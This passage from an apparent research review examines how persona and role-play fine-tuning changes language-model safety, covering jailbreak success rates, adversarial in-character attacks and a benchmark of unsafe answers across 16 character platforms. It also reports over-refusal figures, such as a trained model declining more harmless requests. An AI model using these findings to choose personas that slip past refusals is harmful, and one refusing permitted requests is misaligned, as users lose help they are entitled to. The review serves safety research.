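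Removing the everyday situations supports the same conclusion, that more of the kind character's dialogue made this model more helpful but easier to attack. Without the situations, the kind character made up less of the training data and refusals made up more. SSRFT's attack success rate on LRC-4B fell to 2.63%, but the model fully answered only 25.6% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 48.8% when the situations were included.

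The character may still have improved the refusals themselves. Some attacks bypass a model's usual opening words of refusal, so it has to recognise the danger later in its reply. On the base models, these attacks succeeded less than half as often after SSRFT as after training on plain refusals. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, however, they succeeded more often after SSRFT (28.58%) than on the original model (22.50%). The researchers did not train a character who declines for moral reasons but is otherwise unpleasant, so the benefit could come more from giving reasons than from being kind.

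### Disagreeing with "I insult people"

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes Latent Personality Alignment, a method that uses no harmful requests. It trains a model to say that it disagrees with 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people" and "I shirk my duties".

Ordinary fine-tuning on so few sentences would probably change little, so the researchers made the task harder. At each step, they searched for a small disturbance $\delta$ to the model's activations $f(x)$ that would push it towards agreeing. They then trained the weights to make it disagree anyway:

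$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \; -\ln p_\theta(\text{disagree} \mid f(x) + \delta).$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ caps the disturbance. After 30 such steps, Qwen3-8B gave almost no harmful answers to direct requests or to five kinds of jailbreak, and its scores on general knowledge and arithmetic barely changed. On Mistral-7B, eight steps lowered the success rate of direct requests from 79% to 33%, and the success rates of most jailbreaks fell further.

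The training also made the model somewhat more cautious about harmless requests. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the trained model refused 66%, so it turned down more than a quarter of the requests the original had answered. A comparison model trained in a similar way on thousands of explicitly harmful requests refused 99%.

A low attack success rate alone doesn't show that a model has acquired a good character. As a check, the researchers also trained some models to claim the bad traits and deny the good ones, and others on shuffled answers or on traits with no bearing on safety, such as an interest in art. These models could also reach low attack success rates, but they lost much more general ability than the models trained on consistent, relevant statements.

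Many of the statements describe low agreeableness, with wording like "I contradict others". Training a model to reject such descriptions of itself made it refuse more. Cheung and Yang also got more refusals from dialogues with disagreeable users. These results are compatible because the first concerns the model's personality and the second the user's, but together they make it hard to defend any general rule that agreeable training is dangerous.

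### Kindness and willingness to please

How much safety a model loses does not depend only on where its character falls between hero and villain. Su and colleagues' sycophantic assistant wishes nobody harm but still did badly, and Zhao and colleagues' benign Hawking model gave a user advice on making bullets. The pleasant characters that did badly all readily go along with the user, whereas SSRFT's kind character came with explicit examples of saying no.

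A model's willingness to please may therefore affect its safety separately from its moral character. *Persona vectors*, which locates directions for personality traits in a model's activations, also treats evil and sycophancy as separate traits. But willingness to please covers more than one behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models agreed with more false beliefs but did not comply with more harmful requests.

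A persona's effect on safety can also depend on how researchers give it to the model. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports that prompting models to be less conscientious lowers their scores on several safety-related tests, including one for sycophancy. In *Persona Non Grata* (2026), Li, Yang and colleagues found that a conscientious and agreeable persona was among the safest on Llama-3.1-8B when they prompted it, but the most dangerous when they steered the model's activations to produce it, with an attack success rate of 81.8%. On larger Gemma and Qwen models, steering did little harm with any persona. Neither study fine-tuned its models on a character, so neither shows which pattern a trained character would follow.

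Four characters would be enough to separate the effect of morals on safety from that of willingness to please: a kind friend who agrees to everything, a kind nurse who refuses when she should, a cruel henchman who obeys every order, and a cruel recluse who helps nobody. Researchers could write each character's answers to the same harmless questions, train a separate model on each set, and grade how much usable help each model gives with harmful requests. If morals matter most, the henchman and recluse models should be the most dangerous. If willingness to please matters most, the friend model should be about as dangerous as the henchman model, and the recluse model might be safer than either.

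## Role-play training that includes safe answers

Role-play training can make a model safer in its role if the training data show the character handling risky requests well. Kuaishou GameMind Lab (2026), in *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*, describes game characters that scored higher on three safety tests after fine-tuning than before. Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026), in *When Personas Become Harmful*, trained models to play people with extreme views and made the models' answers less harmful. Both teams ran their main safety tests with the models in role, so their results give little evidence about refusals outside it.

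### Answers to risky requests

RoleBench contains no refusals, so training on it can't reinforce them. If a character's training data include refusals or safe in-character replies, SFT reinforces these replies just as it reinforces a catchphrase. Fine-tuning on Gaston's dialogue with such replies is therefore a different treatment from fine-tuning without them, even though both produce a "Gaston model".

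Adding a few safe answers to the training data has had mixed results. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports, citing earlier work, that when refusals make up about 5% of the training data, models often respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. But SafeInstr, which adds a few safety examples to the data, prevented only 17% of Llama's safety loss in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Eiras and colleagues found that safety examples work better when they copy the task's format, so a refusal in Gaston's voice might protect a Gaston model better than a chatbot's standard apology, though none of these studies compares the two.

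### How Kuaishou trained its characters

GameMind Lab, part of the Chinese video company Kuaishou, took 12 characters from a novel and invented 13 more for the same fictional world. Each character had one profile for male users and one for female users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the characters, and Qwen2.5-14B played ten types of user. The simulated users received temporary instructions, such as to change the subject, ask about the fictional world or attack the character with adversarial prompts. Each pairing had 20 dialogues, which makes 10,000 in total if every profile was paired with every type of user.

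The lab doesn't describe a separate safety dataset. Any safe answers to the simulated attacks came from Claude, which has its own safety training. The report gives no examples or count of these answers, so we can only infer that many were refusals or deflections.

Training had three stages. First came full-parameter SFT on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, with two passes over the data. Reinforcement learning followed, in which the model writes replies and training favours the ones that earn a reward:

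$$r = \min(r_{\text{format}},\, r_{\text{length}},\, r_{\text{diversity}}).$$

Each part of the reward is 0 or 1. A reply earns the reward only if it follows the formatting rules, contains no more than 100 characters of speech and doesn't closely repeat an earlier line. The reward doesn't measure safety, so a short, original and well-formatted answer to a harmful request would earn the full reward.

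The third stage, distillation, starts again from the original Qwen3 model as the student and uses the role-play model as its teacher. The student writes a reply, and each word $y_t$ earns

$$r_t = \ln p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \ln p_{\text{student}}(y_t).$$

If the student opens a reply with "Sure" with probability 0.40 and the teacher with probability 0.05, the reward is $\ln(0.05/0.40) \approx -2.1$, so training makes "Sure" less likely. A second round of distillation uses only dialogues about the fictional world and pulls the student's probabilities more directly towards the teacher's. This round gives less weight to later words in a reply once the two models have diverged.

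| Qwen3-8B | Adversarial | Political | Sexual | World knowledge | Agent skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.49 | 81.95 | 95.20 | 1.90 | 24.83 |
| After SFT | 73.51 | 97.74 | 97.87 | 38.10 | 12.53 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.68 | 97.36 | 98.16 | 34.29 | 12.55 |
| After first distillation | 78.50 | 98.21 | 98.40 | 9.52 | 24.83 |
| After second distillation | 79.37 | 97.39 | 97.87 | 32.86 | 24.78 |

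All scores are out of 100, and higher is better. The smaller model improved too, from 31.53 to 70.90 on the adversarial test after SFT and from 63.90 to 93.22 on the political one.

SFT halved the agent score, which measures how well a model calls outside tools. On the part of that test that checks whether the model recognises when none of its tools is relevant, the score fell from 79.69 to 8.96. The model had become better at declining political questions, but this didn't carry over to tool use, where it became much worse at holding back from pointless calls.

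The first distillation restored the agent score and kept the safety gains, so the gains don't depend on general damage to the model. They don't depend on knowledge of the novel either, because the world-knowledge score was only 9.52 at that point.

### What the KuaiRP safety scores measure

The lab's "Base" model is almost certainly the released Qwen3 chat model, which could already call tools and refuse most sexual requests. In the safety tests, it received a character profile, as the other models did, plus a limit on reply length. The tests therefore compare playing a character from a prompt alone with playing one after training, and the improvement comes mainly from the training.

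The largest improvement, the 31-point rise on the adversarial test, could partly reflect better acting rather than better safety. The test measures whether a user can talk the model out of its character or its task, for instance by exploiting a loophole in the profile. A model playing a knight would presumably pass if it refused to drop the role and write Python code.

The political test rewards avoiding sensitive political topics, which matters to a games company but is a weak measure of harm. The sexual-content test is the closest to the refusal tests in other studies. The original model failed it only 4.80% of the time, which left little room to improve, and SFT reduced that to 2.13%. None of the three tests specifically covers requests such as how to make a weapon.

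These are also the developer's own figures. The lab doesn't give the number of safety prompts, name the model that judged the answers, or say whether the test attacks resembled those in the training dialogues. If they did, the scores would overstate how well the characters resist new attacks.

The lab didn't measure over-refusal, so a model playing a swordsman could refuse to explain how to sharpen a blade without losing points on these tests. *TRACE BENCH* (2026), the lab's role-play test, provides some indirect evidence that this isn't a serious problem. In it, a model plays the user and checks whether the character behaves as its profile requires. The 8B model scored 85.30 for character consistency before training and 86.07 at the end, so it can't have been refusing everything, though it could have become slightly too cautious.

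The result may not extend to stronger models. When the lab repeated its experiments on the newer Qwen3.5-9B, role-play didn't reliably improve, because the original model was already good at staying in character. The report gives no safety scores for that model.

### Extreme personas with milder answers

Shen and colleagues studied a different kind of character, an ordinary person with strong values who comments on a controversial subject. They gave each of about 11,000 topics from debates and news a pair of personas with opposing views. GPT-4.1 then made the topics more divisive and the personas more extreme until GPT-4o-mini gave a harmful answer while playing them. This worked for 47% of the debate topics and 55% of the news topics.

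They next had a language model rewrite the harmful answers to respect human dignity while keeping the persona's values, following UNESCO's principles of global citizenship. The rewritten answers, which still expressed an opinion where a stock refusal would not, became the targets for SFT with LoRA.

GPT-4o-mini scored the answers on two scales from 0 to 1. Harmfulness measures how much an answer violates the UNESCO principles and encourages discrimination, hatred, exclusion or dehumanisation. Faithfulness measures how well the answer reflects the persona's values and beliefs. Each table cell gives harmfulness, then faithfulness.

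| Model | Untrained, no persona | Untrained, with persona | SFT, with persona | SFT then DPO, with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.113 / 0.401 | 0.619 / 0.809 | 0.369 / 0.728 | 0.373 / 0.737 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.078 / 0.359 | 0.647 / 0.816 | 0.394 / 0.769 | 0.357 / 0.734 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.051 / 0.142 | 0.574 / 0.789 | 0.251 / 0.671 | 0.176 / 0.561 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.035 / 0.159 | 0.420 / 0.639 | 0.268 / 0.649 | 0.198 / 0.578 |
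| Qwen3-14B | 0.026 / 0.176 | 0.616 / 0.842 | 0.245 / 0.635 | 0.196 / 0.580 |

SFT lowered harmfulness by 0.152 (Qwen3-8B) to 0.371 (Qwen3-14B) relative to the untrained model playing the same persona, and faithfulness stayed above 0.63. This removed 39% to 63% of the harm that the persona prompt had added, so every trained model was still much more harmful in the role than the original model was without a persona.

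DPO reduced harmfulness further on four of the five models but made those four less faithful. On Llama, it lowered harmfulness by another 0.075 and faithfulness by 0.110. DPO had made Tang and colleagues' models less safe, but here the training used the safer rewrites as the preferred answers.

The risk also depended on the persona's values. Before any training, GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers in 72.4% of cases when playing personas built around power and 59.7% for tradition, compared with 37.8% for universalism (tolerance and concern for all people) and 33.3% for stimulation (love of novelty and excitement). The gap is too large to be chance, even with only 76 power personas. Part of the gap follows from the definition of harm, since a persona who believes in dominance is more likely to conflict with principles of equality and diversity.

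SFT reduced harmfulness most on topics related to universalism and benevolence. The personas lost some faithfulness on every type of topic except stimulation.

Human checks suggest that the harmfulness scores may be too low for milder answers. Three annotators agreed with 93% of the model judge's "harmful" labels, but they found harm in 24% of the in-persona answers that the judge had called safe. The 24% figure comes from only 15 answers. If it is typical, the judge missed some of the harm that remained after training.

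Shen and colleagues ran one toxicity test without a persona, using RealToxicityPrompts on the two Gemma models. The test gives a model the start of a text and measures how toxic its continuation is. After training, the score fell from 0.00503 to 0.00387 on the 4B model and from 0.00575 to 0.00461 on the 12B model. Training on extreme personas therefore didn't make the models' default language more toxic, at least when the target answers were mild. But the scores were close to zero from the start, and the test doesn't measure whether a model will help with a crime. A test with AdvBench would have shown whether the models still refused harmful requests outside the role.

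### The same personas with and without harmful answers

Another experiment by Shen and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the answers. They trained models on examples labelled from 1 to 5 for safety and for adherence to the persona, so that a user could later ask for any combination of the two. Nearly half of the examples had a safety label of 1 or 2. They also trained a version without the low-safety answers. The scores below are their results for Qwen3-8B.

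| Labels requested | Safety, with harmful answers | Safety, without them | Adherence, with harmful answers | Adherence, without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety 5, adherence 1 | 0.979 | 0.967 | 0.184 | 0.204 |
| Safety 3, adherence 3 | 0.750 | 0.749 | 0.683 | 0.672 |
| Safety 1, adherence 5 | 0.406 | 0.689 | 0.939 | 0.775 |

When the user asked for a faithful persona with little concern for safety, the model trained on harmful answers was far less safe than the other version, but it played the persona better. At the other settings, the two versions were almost equally safe, so the model trained on harmful answers had learned to give them when the labels specified low concern for safety. Su and colleagues' conditional characters behaved similarly.

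The researchers argue that the lowest safety setting makes a model no more harmful than it was before training, but their results for Qwen3-8B cast doubt on this. If safety is 1 minus harmfulness, the trained model scored 0.594 for harmfulness at that setting, while the untrained model scored 0.420 when playing harmful personas.

The comparison is imperfect because leaving out the harmful answers also reduced the number of training examples. It is still better evidence about the effect of the answers than a comparison between KuaiRP and RoleBench models, which also differ in characters, original model and tests.

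### Sixteen character platforms

Studies of small open models can't show how safe commercial characters are. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (NDSS 2026), Wei, Zhang and Tyson tested 3,200 characters, 100 popular ones and 100 others from each of 16 public platforms, including character.ai and JanitorAI. They asked each character 50 harmful questions in fresh chats. On average, 65.1% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models without a character.

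The rates ranged from about 39% on LoveScape to 80% on Joyland, while every general-purpose model stayed below 25%. The researchers left out sexual content for characters marked as adult, so permitted sexual content doesn't explain the gap. The platforms did worst on security threats, manipulation and illegal activities, with median rates around 80%.

The model MD-Judge classified answers as safe or unsafe. Its labels matched the researchers' labels on 85% of a sample of 500 answers, so classification errors are unlikely to account for a 47-point gap.

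To compare characters across platforms, Wei and colleagues subtracted the platform's average unsafe rate from each character's. These features went with higher or lower rates:

| Feature | Less safe than the platform's average | Safer than the platform's average |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Villains, criminals, sex workers and adult content creators: more than 15 points | Doctors, teachers, police |
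| Personality | Cruel, vain or corrupt: about 13 points | Humble, optimistic or diplomatic: about 10 points |
| Relationship to the user | Enemy: 8.2 points | Acquaintance: 4.7 points; friend: 4.2 points |
| Attitude to the user | Dislikes the user: 5 points | Likes the user: 1.9 points |
| Victim of harm in the story | No: 1.5 points | Yes: 3 points |

Characters marked as adult gave unsafe answers more often on all nine platforms where the researchers could compare them, and the difference was statistically significant on five. The character's race made almost no difference. Popular characters were less safe than the others on 13 of the 16 platforms. A company that fine-tuned its model on its users' favourite conversations could therefore be adding unsafe answers to its training data.

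The researchers also trained a classifier to identify the least safe characters from such features. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that are right with the share of unsafe characters it catches, was 0.81 out of 1. It would probably do worse on a real platform, because the researchers left out characters whose unsafe rates were only moderately above average, which are the hardest to classify.

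This evidence that villains give more unsafe answers covers 3,200 characters, so it is much broader than Zhao and colleagues' four refusal rates. It doesn't show that villainy itself causes the unsafe answers, because the features overlap and the table breaks results down by only one feature at a time. A cruel character, for example, is also more likely to be the user's enemy.

### Why the platform gap can't be blamed on fine-tuning

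The platform characters differed from the general-purpose models in at least four ways: the underlying model, any fine-tuning, the role prompt and the platform's filters. Companies mostly keep these details private, and some platforms let users choose the model. The 47-point gap measures the combined effect of these differences.

A role prompt could produce a large gap without any training. In *PersonaHate* (2026), persona prompts alone made three commercial models refuse less often. In Shen and colleagues' work, extreme personas raised untrained models' harmfulness scores from 0.113 or less to at least 0.420. Those personas were designed to cause harm, so the effect of a typical platform character is probably smaller.

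Differences between characters on one platform are even weaker evidence about fine-tuning. A platform with hundreds of thousands of user-made characters is unlikely to train a separate model for each. If its characters share a model, villains' higher rate of unsafe responses comes from their profiles and opening scenes. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, trained a new model for every character.

The platforms' training data could also contain safe answers. Few of the safe answers the platforms gave contained a stock refusal phrase, which Wei and colleagues take as a sign that the platforms lack refusal mechanisms. But a character can also answer safely by changing the subject or scolding the user, without using a stock phrase.

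A platform could separate these causes by turning off its filters and asking its model the same 5,000 questions before and after fine-tuning, with and without a character's profile. If the unsafe rate were already near 65% before fine-tuning, with only the profile added, fine-tuning would explain little of the gap. Fine-tuning on safe in-character answers might even have lowered the rate, but the published comparison couldn't show that.
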